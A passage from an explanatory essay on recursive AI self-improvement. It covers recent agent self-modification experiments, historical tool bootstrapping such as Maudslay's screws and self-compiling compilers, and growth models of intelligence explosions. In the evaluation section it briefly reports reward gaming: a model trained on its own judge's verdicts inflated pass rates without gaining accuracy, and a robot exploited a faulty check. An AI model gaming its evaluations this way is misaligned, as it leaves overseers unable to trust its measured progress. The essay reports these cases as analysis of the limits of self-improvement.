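Nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent. This is good evidence that the system had become better at improving agents, and that the skill was useful outside the subjects where it developed. The meta agents had written software to track the results of each version, and kept notes about what to try next. In one note, the agent wrote that its latest version was accepting 94% of papers and that the previous change had gone too far.

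However, the advantage may be mainly a head start. In a longer experiment with 200 rounds of self-modification, agents that began with an evolved hyperagent reached 0.640 and those that began with the original one reached 0.610, but the difference was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

### AIDE² and the ignition test

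The original hyperagent was a weak designer, so it was easy to beat. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) at the company Weco AI set a harder test in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*. In their system, AIDE², an outer agent rewrites the code of an inner agent. The inner agent works on AI research tasks, such as training a model or speeding up an algorithm, with a fixed budget for each task.

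In eight days without human help, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, seven of which beat the best version so far. The inner agent's score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for a research agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. The final evolved agent also matched or beat the engineers' agent on four benchmarks that were not used in the selection, including one on weather forecasting. The comparison with two years of human work slightly favors AIDE² because it started from a simplified version of an earlier Weco agent.

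The number of accepted rewrites is weaker evidence than it looks. The audit by Chen and colleagues includes a calculation for the case where no proposal is better than the original and scores vary only by chance. In that case, about four of 99 proposals would still set a new record on average. AIDE² accepted seven rewrites in its main run, but only two and four in two other complete runs. The results on the four outside benchmarks are much harder to explain by chance.

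In the main run, a fixed designer improved another system. The outer agent was always the one Weco's engineers had built, running on Claude Opus 4.7, while the inner agents ran on Gemini 3 Flash. To find out whether the process could become recursive, Srikanth and colleagues ran what they call an ignition test. They made the evolved agent from step 47 the outer agent and compared it with the human-designed one. Both started from the same inner agent and had three runs of 50 steps.

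The evolved designer finished with an average score of 0.780 and the human-designed one with 0.782, a result the researchers call inconclusive. The evolved designer, which AIDE² had produced in a few days, was about as good as the human-designed agent that produced it, but there was no sign that it could take the process further.

One designer may also be better than the other despite the tie. The main run had ended at almost the same score, 0.778, so about 0.78 may be close to the most that Gemini 3 Flash can achieve on these tasks with any harness. If so, a better designer would reach that score sooner but not finish higher. The evolved designer reached its final range after about 20 steps and the other after about 40, but with only three runs each, this difference could be due to chance.

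### Results from systems that can also retrain a model

*MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer success. Its system can write training data, edit its harness and adjust the weights of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a small open model. The same model proposes all the changes, without help from a stronger one. People designed the framework and fixed the tests and the rules for releasing a new version. After each full round of changes, the system also revises its policy for choosing what to change next.

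In their swap test, the researchers made two copies of the same improved system and gave each the same budget. The original improver raised one copy's score by 4.9 points, and the updated improver raised the other's by 7.2 points, nearly 50% more.

The later improver also did better than the earlier one in two of the other three swap tests that the audit counts. The third test involved STOP, an earlier system in which a program for improving programs works on its own code. The improved version of that program did better than the original when it ran on GPT-4, but not on Mixtral or the weaker GPT-3.5. So the same method may be recursive with one model and not with another.

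*RSI-Env* (November 2026) describes an agent that modified first its harness and then its model's weights. The agent scored 82% on a test of factual knowledge, then edited its own harness and reached 85%. The improved agent wrote 48 training examples and used them to train a new version of its model, which raised the score to 88%. This is a small example of a system helping to produce its own successor, although people built the environment in which it did so. Gains on the target test sometimes came with losses elsewhere, and stronger outside improvers did not consistently produce better results.

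### Were the gains slowing down?

| System | Length | Change in score | Near the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 80 new agents | 20% to 50% on SWE-bench | Set a new record after agent 56 |
| Hyperagents | 100 rounds | 0 to 0.710 on paper review | Probably slowing, judging by the mathematics test |
| AIDE² | 99 proposals | 0.703 to 0.778 | Five accepted rewrites in the first 50 steps, two in the rest |
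| MetaRSI | 5 terms | Up 26.2 points | Last term added 1.4 points |
| RSI-Env | 2 steps | 82% to 88% | Two equal gains of 3 points |

MetaRSI is the most informative of these experiments because it tested the system both with and without updates to the improver. Over five terms, the total gain was 26.2 points with updates and 20.7 without. But by the fifth term, the gain per term had fallen to 1.4 points with updates and 0.7 without. A system can therefore become a better improver while its progress slows, in this case apparently because further improvements became harder to find faster than the improver got better.

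This resembles the chain with shrinking gains in the discussion of Chalmers's argument. Between the second and fifth terms, the gain with updates fell from 7.2 points to 1.4, a drop of roughly 40% per term. If it kept falling at that rate, all later terms combined would add only about two more points.

Improvement has slowed even more sharply in other experiments. The audit by Chen and colleagues describes a system for reading heart recordings whose average gain on outside tests fell from 13.07 points in the first round to 3.01 in the second and 0.38 in the third. In another set of experiments, agents often kept searching after reaching their best score, and 78% of those searches ended with a result worse than that best score.

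Slowing on a fixed test doesn't prove that self-improvement in general has diminishing returns. A score can't rise above 100%, and the tasks a system still fails are usually the hardest. Most of these systems also had a fixed model and a small budget, whereas a large laboratory can train a new model and buy more chips. The experiments do rule out the idea that a system will speed up simply because it can edit its own improvement procedure, since none of the five systems has shown sustained acceleration.

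### Why evaluation sets the limit

In their survey of 1,250 papers, Chen and colleagues distinguish bounded self-refinement from open-ended self-improvement. A bounded system improves against a fixed external standard, such as a set of programming tests. An open-ended system can also change the standard or other parts of the process that determines what counts as better. Nearly all the papers are about bounded systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE², which could rewrite their agents' code but not the tests used to select the agents.

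A fixed standard prevents the system from making its own test easier, but it also limits what the system can learn. If agents are tested only on programming, a change that makes one better at biology will not help it survive. People can add a biology test, but then they are choosing the direction of improvement. An open-ended system would have to find new standards itself, and could easily choose ones that are just easier to meet, as happened with Eurisko's self-promoting rule.

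The same thing happens with language models. In one experiment that the audit describes, a model trained on the verdicts of its own judge. The share of answers the judge passed rose from 72% to 94%, but the share that were correct stayed at 20%. Judges from other model families accepted many of the same mistakes, so adding one of them would not have solved the problem.

Chen and colleagues rank the signals that can guide improvement by reliability, from formal proof checkers at the top to a model's unaided opinion of its own work at the bottom. They find that researchers have demonstrated stronger self-improvement where the signals are more reliable. When models revised their own translations of literary works, the style became more fluent, but accuracy improved less consistently.

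The experiments so far also support the earlier point that self-improvement is easiest where a computer can check the work. Tan and colleagues counted 55 self-improvement loops in 22 fields, and 53 of the loops relied on executable tests, exact answers, simulations or attempts to reproduce a known result. They found none in fields such as history and economics, even though models can provide a good deal of information about both.

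Robots face a further difficulty, because each test takes time and wears out equipment. They can also exploit a faulty test. The audit describes a robot system that accepted new skills only after they passed several checks, but never completed its target task in 123 rounds. It had learned to stop exactly on the edge of the zone that counted as reaching an object. People repaired the system's software about twice for every skill it accepted. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) concludes that robots have improved both their behaviour and their learning procedures through experience, but that no physical study it reviewed has yet isolated a gain from recursion.

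## Tools that helped to make better tools

The Darwin Gödel Machine ran for about two weeks, but engineers have used tools to make better tools for centuries. Some of these tools seem to require an existing one to make the first. A screw-cutting lathe contains an accurate screw, which a machinist would normally cut on a screw-cutting lathe. A compiler is itself a program that has to be compiled. Engineers design chips on computers that contain chips.

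### Three plates

A machinist can check whether a metal plate is flat by pressing it against another flat plate, but the first flat plate had to be made without one. Grace's Guide's *Joseph Whitworth* reproduces the English engineer's account of how he did this in the 1830s. He coated one plate thinly with colouring matter and rubbed another over it. The colour rubbed off only onto the high spots, which he scraped away, and he repeated this until the two plates fitted.

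Two plates can fit without being flat, because one may bulge where the other is hollow. Whitworth therefore made a third plate and adjusted all of them until every pair fitted. Call the plates A, B and C, and let a, b and c stand for how far the centre of each plate rises above its rim, with a negative number for a hollow. Two plates fit face to face only if their heights cancel:

a + b = 0

b + c = 0

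a + c = 0

The first two equations give a = c. The last one then becomes 2a = 0, so a, b and c are all zero. Without plate C, only the first equation would remain, and a bulge of 3 on one plate and a hollow of 3 on the other would also satisfy it.

Suppose plate A bulges by 3 thousandths of a millimetre and plate B is hollow by 3, so they fit. The machinist scrapes plate C until it fits A, which makes C hollow by 3 as well. When B and C are placed together, they touch only at their rims, with a gap of 6 in the middle. Scraping 3 off each rim makes both flat, and either one will then reveal the bulge in A. Real plates need many rounds because the scraping isn't perfect either. The machinist also has to compare the plates in different positions, because three plates with the same slight twist can fit in every pair until one is given a quarter turn.

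The workshop of the London toolmaker Henry Maudslay already used the method when Whitworth worked there, although Whitworth usually gets the credit for it. Today in Science History's *Henry Maudslay* (1916) quotes James Nasmyth, who also worked for Maudslay and thought the method was "a very old mechanical 'dodge'". Nasmyth remembered plates so flat that one would float above another on a thin layer of air.

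The planing machine that shaped the rough plates could not have made anything so flat. The extra accuracy came from comparing the plates, which works because only flat surfaces fit one another in every pairing and position. *The testing of plane surfaces* calls three plates the only way to originate a true plane, but adds that the result is true only within the limits of the colour test. Once the colour no longer shows any high spots, further rounds achieve nothing without a finer test. Many other techniques now do without an accurate original, and *Self-Calibration*, by Evans, Hocken and Estler, surveys methods of measuring parts without any externally calibrated reference.

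### Lead screws

In a screw-cutting lathe, a long screw called the lead screw moves the cutting tool along a turning bar. The lathe copies the lead screw's thread onto the bar, along with its errors. The sceptic's premise that a maker can pass on only what it already has seems to fit this machine well. Battison (1966), in *Screw-Thread Cutting by the Master-Screw Method since 1480*, similarly says that the slides guiding the tool on Maudslay's lathe could give the work only the accuracy their maker had put into them.

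People made the earliest screws without a lathe. In *On Originating Screws*, Holtzapffel thinks they probably glued a sloping piece of paper round an iron cylinder and cut along its edge with a knife or file. He also describes how Anthony Robinson, a workman at the Soho works in Birmingham, made a seven-foot screw. Robinson marked the thread on paper, punched the lines through to the metal, and cut a rough thread with a chisel and file. He then poured molten lead and tin around it to form a nut, fixed cutters to this, and turned the screw through it. The rough thread guided the cutters that finished the screw. Robinson had already cut that thread by hand, so the screw did not create itself.

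Maudslay pressed a slanting knife into a turning cylinder of wood or soft metal, and the angle of the knife carried it along the cylinder and traced a thread. According to *Henry Maudslay* in Grace's Guide, he made hundreds of screws this way and chose the most suitable one as the lead screw for a lathe. He built his first screw-cutting lathe a few years before 1800.

Maudslay then spent years making screws that were better than the ones that guided their cutting. Holtzapffel describes several of the techniques Maudslay used in *Maudslay's Methods Of Originating Screws*. Maudslay turned the lead screw end for end and used different parts of it, so that its errors fell in different places. He also linked two lead screws with a bar and let the middle of the bar move the tool, so that the tool followed their average. If two screws have independent errors of the same typical size, their average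 has an error about 71% as large, but averaging doesn't reduce an error that both screws share.

A long nut has a similar effect within one screw. Maudslay made a nut 12 inches long that gripped 600 threads at once, so a fault in any one thread hardly affected the nut's position. The Encyclopædia Britannica later described how to make a screw for ruling optical gratings, which are surfaces with very fine, evenly spaced lines. The maker cut the screw and then ground it with a nut longer than the finished screw.

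Maudslay could also cancel an error once he had measured it. One of his brass screws was about seven feet long and wrong by almost a sixteenth of an inch. He added a lever with one arm ten times as long as the other. As the tool moved along the lathe, a sloping bar pushed the long arm, and the short arm shifted the tool by a tenth as much. A bar that sloped by five eighths of an inch over the whole length would gradually shift the tool by a sixteenth, enough to correct the new screw even though the old one was still inaccurate.

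Error correction works only for errors that repeat. *Three Dimensional Metrology* describes an error-correction experiment for which researchers chose a modern measuring machine that was already very accurate and whose movements repeated to within about 25 nanometres. A less accurate machine would have had more room for improvement, but most such machines had large random errors, which correction could not remove.

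Maudslay's progress also depended on other people's instruments. He and his friend Mr Barton each made a 15-inch screw, using different methods. The two screws agreed along their whole length when laid side by side, and both men thought them perfect. In 1810 the instrument maker Edward Troughton examined the screws with two powerful microscopes and found errors all along them. Maudslay and Barton could start correcting the errors only after Troughton found them, and according to Holtzapffel they eventually succeeded.

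Progress in screw-making sped up, but not steadily. Battison traces the screw-cutting lathe back to a German drawing of 1483, which shows a lead screw and a second screw that moves the tool in and out. Three hundred years later, some lathes still lacked that second screw. Then, according to Holtzapffel (quoted in Today in Science History), Maudslay brought about nearly the whole change to modern screw-making between 1800 and 1810. Better lathes were only part of the reason. Steam power had created a large market for machinery, Maudslay spent heavily on his experiments, and the men he trained took his methods to other workshops. Some improvements also had to wait for different tools. According to Grace's Guide, long, straight lathe guides were hard to make accurately until the planing machine arrived.

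Maudslay's measuring instrument could detect differences of about a thousandth of an inch. In 1851 Whitworth exhibited a system with a theoretical resolution of a millionth of an inch. Another thousandfold gain would reach a billionth of an inch, less than the width of an atom, so toolmakers could not have repeated that gain indefinitely.

### Compilers that compile themselves

A compiler translates a program from a language that people can read into machine code, the numeric instructions that a processor carries out. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, so the compiler seems to need a working copy of itself before it can run.

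In 1962 Tim Hart and Mike Levin at MIT wrote a compiler for the language Lisp in Lisp itself. They already had a Lisp interpreter, which carries out a program's instructions without first translating the whole text. They used the interpreter to run the compiler on its own text. This produced a machine-code version of the compiler, which ran about 40 times faster than the interpreted one.

Repeating the process would not have given another fortyfold gain. GCC, a widely used free compiler, shows why. Its standard build has three stages:

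1. An existing compiler translates the text of the new GCC, which produces stage 1.
2. Stage 1 translates the same text, which produces stage 2.
3. Stage 2 translates the same text again, which produces stage 3.

Stage 1 translates programs in the new way, but it may run slowly because the old compiler produced its machine code. The new compiler produced the machine code of stage 2, so stage 2 benefits fully from the new version. Stage 3 should be identical to stage 2, and any difference is a sign of a bug. If they match, the compiler has reached the point where x = f(x) in the notation for a chain of versions, and it can improve again only if someone changes its source code.

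The people behind Guix, a collection of free software, have rebuilt the path from a tiny program to modern compilers. In 2023 they announced that they could build more than 22,000 packages from a starting program of 357 bytes, about as many characters as a short paragraph. The main steps are these:

| Program | What it does | What produces it |
|---|---|---|
| hex0 | Turns typed hexadecimal digits into bytes | People, who wrote its 357 bytes |
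| Small assemblers | Let programmers use names for instructions and locations | hex0 and then one another |
| A simple C compiler | Translates part of the language C | The assemblers |
| GNU Mes | Runs a larger C compiler written in another language, Scheme | The simple C compilers |
| TinyCC | Translates most C programs | The compiler in GNU Mes |
| GCC from 2001 | Translates large C programs into faster machine code | TinyCC |
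| Modern GCC | Also translates newer languages and features | Earlier versions of GCC |

Each program exists before the next one, and people wrote the first by hand. The final compiler gets almost none of its abilities from the 357 bytes. They come from source code that thousands of programmers wrote over several decades, which is added from outside at every step. The build also needs a working computer, an operating system and a much larger ready-made program to direct it. A computer can rerun the whole chain in hours or days, but doing so doesn't write the next version of the source code.

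The order of the builds matters for security too. In 1984 Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained how a compiler could secretly add a back door to every new copy of itself, even if its source code contained no trace of one. The Guix chain makes such a back door much easier to rule out, because a person can check the starting program byte by byte.

Compilers clearly make later compilers faster to write, since nobody has to write a modern one in machine code. But recompiling a compiler from unchanged source code stops producing gains after one or two generations, and further gains depend on how fast people have new ideas.

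### Computers that help to design chips

Intel's engineers drew the layout of the 4004, an early microprocessor with about 2,300 transistors, by hand in 1970 and 1971. Workers then cut the pattern into sheets of red plastic film. Nvidia's Blackwell processor of 2024 has 208 billion transistors on two joined chips, about 90 million times as many. If one person could lay out 2,300 transistors a month, they would need about 7.5 million years to lay out a Blackwell by hand.

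Software took over the work of chip design roughly in this order:

| Period | Work that moved to software | What people still did |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1970s | Predicting how a circuit would behave | Design the circuit and interpret the results |
| 1970s | Storing layouts and checking them against the factory's rules | Draw most of the layout |
| 1980s | Placing standard parts and routing the wires between them | Choose the parts and arrange the large blocks |
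| Late 1980s | Turning a written description of a chip's behaviour into logic gates | Write the description and set targets for speed and size |
| 1990s | Proving that two versions of a circuit behave in the same way | Decide what the chip should do and what to prove |

Some large companies had automated parts of this work earlier, so the dates show when each method became common. People generally automated routine, checkable work first and still decided what to build themselves. In 2021 Google researchers reported that a machine-learning system could arrange the large blocks of a chip in under six hours, and that Google had used it for chips that run AI. Other researchers have disputed whether it beats the best ordinary design software.

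The circle again disappears once each chip is dated. Engineers drew the first chips by hand and designed each later generation on computers that contained earlier chips. But each new chip also required enormous outside inputs, including a factory, machines that print the pattern, very pure materials and many engineers. Better design software supplies none of these directly.

In the 1990s SEMATECH, a consortium of American chip makers, estimated that the number of transistors on a chip was growing by about 58% a year, while the number that one designer could handle was growing by only about 21%, even as design tools improved. At those rates, a company that designed every chip from scratch would have had to double its design team about every two and a half years. Companies instead used larger teams and reused blocks from earlier chips.

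So computers made chip designers far more productive without making chip design speed up on its own. Moore's law, the roughly regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, also depended on a growing research effort. In 2008 Yudkowsky doubted that using computers to make computers helped enough to raise k, the amount of further improvement that each improvement leads to, above 1. The SEMATECH figures fit his view, although they don't measure k directly.

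### Engelbart and the tools that were supposed to take off

Yudkowsky made that remark in a debate with Robin Hanson over whether the history of tools is a good guide to AI. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their blog posts. Hanson begins with tools that "aid" one another. Tool A might help people improve tool B, which helps them improve C, which helps them improve A. When such a cycle is short and strong, all the tools can improve quickly, but the burst usually ends soon. He counts at most three bursts in human history that were large and lasting enough to substantially change the growth rate of the world economy.

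He then imagines a company called UberTool. It keeps its best tools secret and uses them only to make better tools, until it is productive enough to take over most industries. Hanson asks what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

Hanson thinks Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, came closest to trying it. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to augment human intellect, which he defined as "increasing the capability of a man to approach a complex problem situation" (quoted in Nielsen 2015). His team was to build tools that would help it build better tools. In 1968 he showed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco.

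Hanson thinks that Engelbart's team had nearly everything a takeoff should need, though Engelbart never claimed that it would take over the world. The team understood the most powerful invention of the century earlier than almost anyone else, and it had skilled people and a plan to use its tools to make better ones. Yet the tools did not make the team radically productive, even at making tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up.

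Hanson's explanation is that most tools need not only a few key insights but also thousands of small ones, which a large community of builders and users accumulates over time. He doubts that travelling forward in time to see a modern computer would have helped Engelbart much. He also asks why anyone should expect a single AI mind, or a small group of them, to succeed with UberTool's plan if that plan is unreasonable.

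Yudkowsky replies that Engelbart's tools never improved the most important part of the system, the human brain. They helped with the visible parts of intellectual work, such as moving text around a page, but most of the effort of writing goes into thinking of good sentences and arguments. If Engelbart expected easier editing to make writers 20% more productive, but overestimated tenfold how much of their effort went into struggling with the typewriter, the real gain would be only 2%.

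Yudkowsky compared Engelbart's tools to a compiler that optimises its own code and gets faster only once. Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky really believed that modern computers made an office worker only 10% more productive than one in 1950, even at creating computer tools. Yudkowsky answered that the size of the gain mattered less than whether it led to tools that produced further gains.

He also argues that if a company creates only 1% of the progress it uses, making its own researchers 50% more productive speeds up that progress by only 0.5%. The other 99% comes from suppliers and researchers elsewhere, who don't have its secret tools. Engelbart would still have had to buy chips from Intel and electricity from a power company. Yudkowsky thinks an UberTool that was itself a mind would be different, because it could take over more and more of the intellectual work that Engelbart had to leave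 to others.

This reply is right that AI differs from earlier tools. People devised the three-plate method and wrote each new version of a compiler. Language models now write code and help to find proofs, work that Engelbart's machines left to people. His failure is therefore weaker evidence about AI than it seemed in 2008.

But the reply is weaker against Hanson's point about small insights. Maudslay needed a better way to average errors, a lever to cancel them and someone else's microscopes to find the errors that remained. A more intelligent toolmaker would probably have thought of the lever sooner, but would still have needed the microscopes. An AI designer that depends on outside chips, factories and slow experiments has the same problem, however good its ideas are.

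Yudkowsky also accepts that a system can gradually become less dependent on outsiders. In a later post about self-replicating machines, he points out that one might make 25%, 50%, 90% or even 99% of its own parts and still need an expensive chip from elsewhere. Several countries could approach full self-replication together, without any of them necessarily getting a sudden advantage. The same could happen with AI research if different laboratories automate a growing share of it at about the same time.

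### Kelly's longer view

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired* magazine, thinks the process is much older than lathes. The blog post *Shifts. Singularity. Evolution. Oh & Wealth* (2008) quotes his suggestion that evolution is a kind of learning and could therefore count as intelligence. On this definition, "intelligence has been bootstrapping itself with smarter stuff all along", with no sudden break. He compares this to the origin of language, which he thinks was too gradual for anyone involved to notice. He illustrates the point with a friend's story in which a caveman excitedly tells the others that they are talking, and they take no interest.

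Kelly's view fits the history of the three plates, the lead screw and the compiler, since each began with something cruder. It is less useful for predicting how fast AI will improve, because his definition covers processes that run at very different speeds. In natural selection, each generation had to grow up and reproduce, while Maudslay could cut a new screw, test it and put it into a lathe. An unbroken process can also speed up enough for people to notice. The origin of language may have been imperceptible, but English engineers saw screw-making change almost completely in ten years.

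## How the time per generation shapes growth

Chalmers measures his chain of designers in generations, not years. The time it takes to reach superintelligence therefore depends on how long each generation lasts and whether later generations are shorter.

### Models with continuous progress

The simplest models leave generations out and treat progress as continuous. Let A stand for the capability of AI on some scale, and dA/dt for the speed at which A is rising at a given moment. Many models then have this form:

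dA/dt = kA^r

Here k sets the overall pace, and r measures how strongly capability feeds back into progress. The same r determines the outcome in Cunningham and colleagues' model. If r is 0, progress moves at the same speed at every level of capability. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the speed, and if r is 2, doubling A quadruples it.

The effect is easiest to see in the time A takes to double. Going from 2 to 4 is twice as far as going from 1 to 2, but progress is 2^r times as fast, so each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. Suppose that the first doubling takes a year:

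| r | Length of each doubling | Time for 10 doublings | Time for 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Twice the last | 1,023 years | About a million years |
| 0.5 | 41% longer than the last | 75 years | 2,470 years |
| 1 | Same as the last | 10 years | 20 years |
| 1.5 | 29% shorter than the last | 3.31 years | 3.41 years |
| 2 | Half the last | Just under 2 years | Just under 2 years |

When r is 1 or less, growth is exponential or slower. When r is above 1, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time. This is called singular growth, and the date on which the model's value becomes infinite is its singularity. With an r of 1.5, for example, A passes every finite level within 3.42 years.

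Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects a real AI to become infinitely capable. The equation may fit well for a while, until something it leaves out becomes dominant. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, recall that in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to two thousand years of world population. The curve's singularity fell on Friday 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed without the population becoming infinite. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), such growth usually slows into an S-shaped curve long before the singularity, and nobody knows at what point the slowing would begin for AI research.

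Even in continuous models, growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in a finite time. Ord's example is dA/dt = A log A, where A could be the number of AI researchers. If they learned a little from one another, each one's contribution might rise with the logarithm of their number. A would then square at regular intervals, going from 10 to 100, to 10,000, to 100 million. Ord admits that this case is narrow in continuous models, since a slight change in the returns to research would remove it.

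### Jones's research equation

To say anything about r, a model needs an account of how research works. Most recent models use an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.5, it takes four times as many researchers to double the pace, because they get in one another's way and often make the same discoveries. The exponent β (beta) allows for ideas becoming harder to find. If β is 1, a team of fixed size adds the same amount to A every year, so the percentage growth rate of A halves each time A doubles.

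With a fixed number of researchers and any β above 0, the equation produces slower-than-exponential growth. Jones attributed the steady growth of technology to growth in the number of people available to do research.

AI could supply researchers much faster than population growth does. Suppose that AI can do research as well as people, and let A be its efficiency, meaning how much work it does with a given amount of computing power, C. The research workforce is then:

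L = CA

Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays constant, the model reduces to the simple one, with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth is singular if λ is greater than β, exponential if they are equal, and slower than exponential if λ is smaller.

For example, let λ be 0.8 and β be 0.5. When AI becomes twice as efficient, the workforce doubles, which would raise the growth rate by 74%. Ideas have also become harder to find, which cuts the growth rate by 29%. The net effect is a rise of 23% with each doubling of efficiency. If the two values change places, the growth rate falls by 19% instead. Estimates of the real values fall on both sides of the threshold. (Some researchers, including Li and colleagues, use the letter r for λ divided by β, which also equals 1 at the threshold.)

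Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, extend this kind of model to several sectors. Because a gain in one sector also speeds up research in the others, automation can offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

Ord points out that A measures efficiency here, so the model describes an explosion of labour, not intelligence. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, thinks this is a serious flaw. Jones's equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. That is hard to believe, and it is equally doubtful that enough copies of a mediocre AI could replace a brilliant one.

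Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency from capability, which he defines as the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Suppose people still have to do a tenth of the work, and nothing can substitute for it. If AI does the rest instantly and for free, the same people can spend all their time on that tenth and complete ten times as much research as before, but no more. Better capability without better efficiency cannot produce an explosion either, because a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks. In his model, an explosion requires both to improve fast enough, and whichever improves more slowly limits the pace.

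### Growth one generation at a time

Continuous equations assume that every gain, however small, speeds up research the moment it happens. Real developers have to finish a new system, test it and put it to work before it can help with the next one. Ord therefore also models growth in separate generations:

A(n+1) = A(n) + f(A(n))

A(n) is the capability of generation n, and f is the amount that it adds in designing the next one.

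The time per generation greatly affects growth. If each generation takes a year and adds the square of current capability, capability starting at 1 grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 over five years. In the continuous version, dA/dt = A², capability A also starts at 1 but approaches infinity by the end of the first year, when the version with generations has only reached 2.

The version with generations never has a singularity. If each generation takes a year, five years contain five generations, and each adds a finite amount to A, so A is still finite at the end. Larger gains make A grow faster, but A can pass every finite level before a fixed date only if infinitely many generations come before that date. That is impossible if every generation takes at least some minimum time, even a millisecond.

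Ord turns this into a theorem. Let T(n) be the time that generation n takes. Growth is singular if and only if both of these statements are true:

- The generation times T(1) + T(2) + T(3) + … add up to a finite total.
- The gains in capability add up to infinity.

If the generation times have a finite total, every generation is complete by some fixed date, and if the gains also have an infinite total, A passes every level before that date. If the times have an infinite total, only finitely many generations finish before any given date, so A is still finite then. If the gains have a finite total, A has a ceiling.

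Infinitely many generations can fit into a finite time only if they get shorter quickly enough. If they take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, the total time has no limit, though it grows slowly and passes ten years only after about 12,000 generations. If they take a year, a quarter of a year, a ninth, a sixteenth and so on, all of them fit into about 20 months.

A singularity is possible even if the gains shrink, as long as they don't shrink too fast. In the chain whose percentage gain halves with every generation, the gains have a finite total, so capability stays below 1.22 even if each generation takes a nanosecond. The chain whose gain is 10% divided by the generation's number eventually passes every level, so it could have a singularity if its generations shortened fast enough.

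Easily meeting one condition does not make up for failing the other. Ord shows this with two processes. In the first, generation n takes 1/n of a year and multiplies A by 2^A, but there is no singularity. In the second, generation n takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01 of a year, and there is a singularity even though each generation adds only 1/n to A.

If both processes start at 1, the first reaches a number with more than 600 digits in about two years and a month. The second gains only about 500 in a century, then passes every finite level in the next seven months. The theorem classifies growth by what happens in the limit, so a process without a singularity can still be far ahead for any period of practical interest.

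Li and colleagues reach a similar result by keeping Jones's equation continuous but assuming that new AI joins the research workforce only after a fixed delay. Any delay removes the singularity. With their illustrative values, the equation has a singularity after about 17 months if there is no delay. With a three-month delay, A eventually squares itself roughly every six and a half months. Growth that is faster than exponential but not singular therefore occurs whenever returns are high enough and a generation takes a fixed time, rather than only in a narrow range of cases.

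### Solomonoff's four years

Ray Solomonoff, whose theory of prediction Hall used against the bootstrap fallacy, also wrote one of the first mathematical accounts of an intelligence explosion. Chalmers quotes a simplified version that Yudkowsky gave in 1996. Suppose that computing speed doubles after every two years of design work, and that AIs as good as human designers take over the work. After two years, they have computers that are twice as fast. They now think twice as fast too, so their next two years of work take one year by the calendar. The doublings after that take half a year, three months, six weeks and so on:

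2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 4 years

After ten doublings, the computers are 1,024 times as fast, and less than a day and a half remains before the four-year mark. The model has a singularity at that point because infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

The AIs themselves experience no speedup, because each doubling takes them two years of work. This is one reason that *Can Intelligence Explode* (Hutter, 2012) compares what superintelligent participants and human observers would experience.

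The original version is more complicated. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, uses two linked equations:

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = 0.173c

Here c is the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, in units where the human community is 1. x is the computing power a dollar buys, and R is the rate of spending on AI researchers. In the first equation, cheaper computing lets the same money buy more artificial researchers. In the second, a larger community makes the price of computing fall faster. The constant 0.173 makes x double every four years when c is 1.

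If R is 1, meaning that a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community, the model reaches a singularity in a little under five years. If spending is a hundred times lower, the singularity comes after a little over 21 years, so the wait is less than five times as long. Solomonoff wrote that infinities in science usually show that the equations are breaking down, so he didn't take this one literally, but he thought a hundredfold growth in the research community was very likely.

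One likely way for the equations to break down is that generations stop getting shorter. Suppose that no generation in the simplified version can take less than three months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to make the new chips however fast their designers think. The first four doublings take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and 3 months, exactly as before. Every later doubling also takes 3 months:

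| Years after AIs take over | Speed with no minimum | Speed with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | Infinite | 32 |
| 5 | – | 512 |
| 10 | – | About 540 million |

From 3.75 years onwards, with t in years, the speed at the end of each generation is:

speed = 16 × 16^(t − 3.75)

This is ordinary exponential growth, with the same percentage gain in every quarter. It is still very fast, since speed doubles eight times as often as it did before the AIs took over. The two columns are identical until the minimum takes effect, so until then nobody could tell from the speeds alone which process was under way.

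Chalmers suggests combining faster computers with the steady chain, so that each generation is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent than the last. The chain would reach 100 times human intelligence in just under four years if the time per generation could shrink without limit, in 15 years with the three-month minimum, and in 98 years if every generation took two years.

Ord thinks a minimum generation time is very likely, and describes the growth it would produce. Progress starts at the exponential pace that human researchers set. It speeds up while AI takes over the work and shortens each generation, then settles at a faster exponential pace when generations can't get any shorter. Eventually it levels off as the room for improvement runs out. Only the transition between the two exponential periods would look like an explosion in the mathematical sense, and it would be temporary.

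### How long a generation could take

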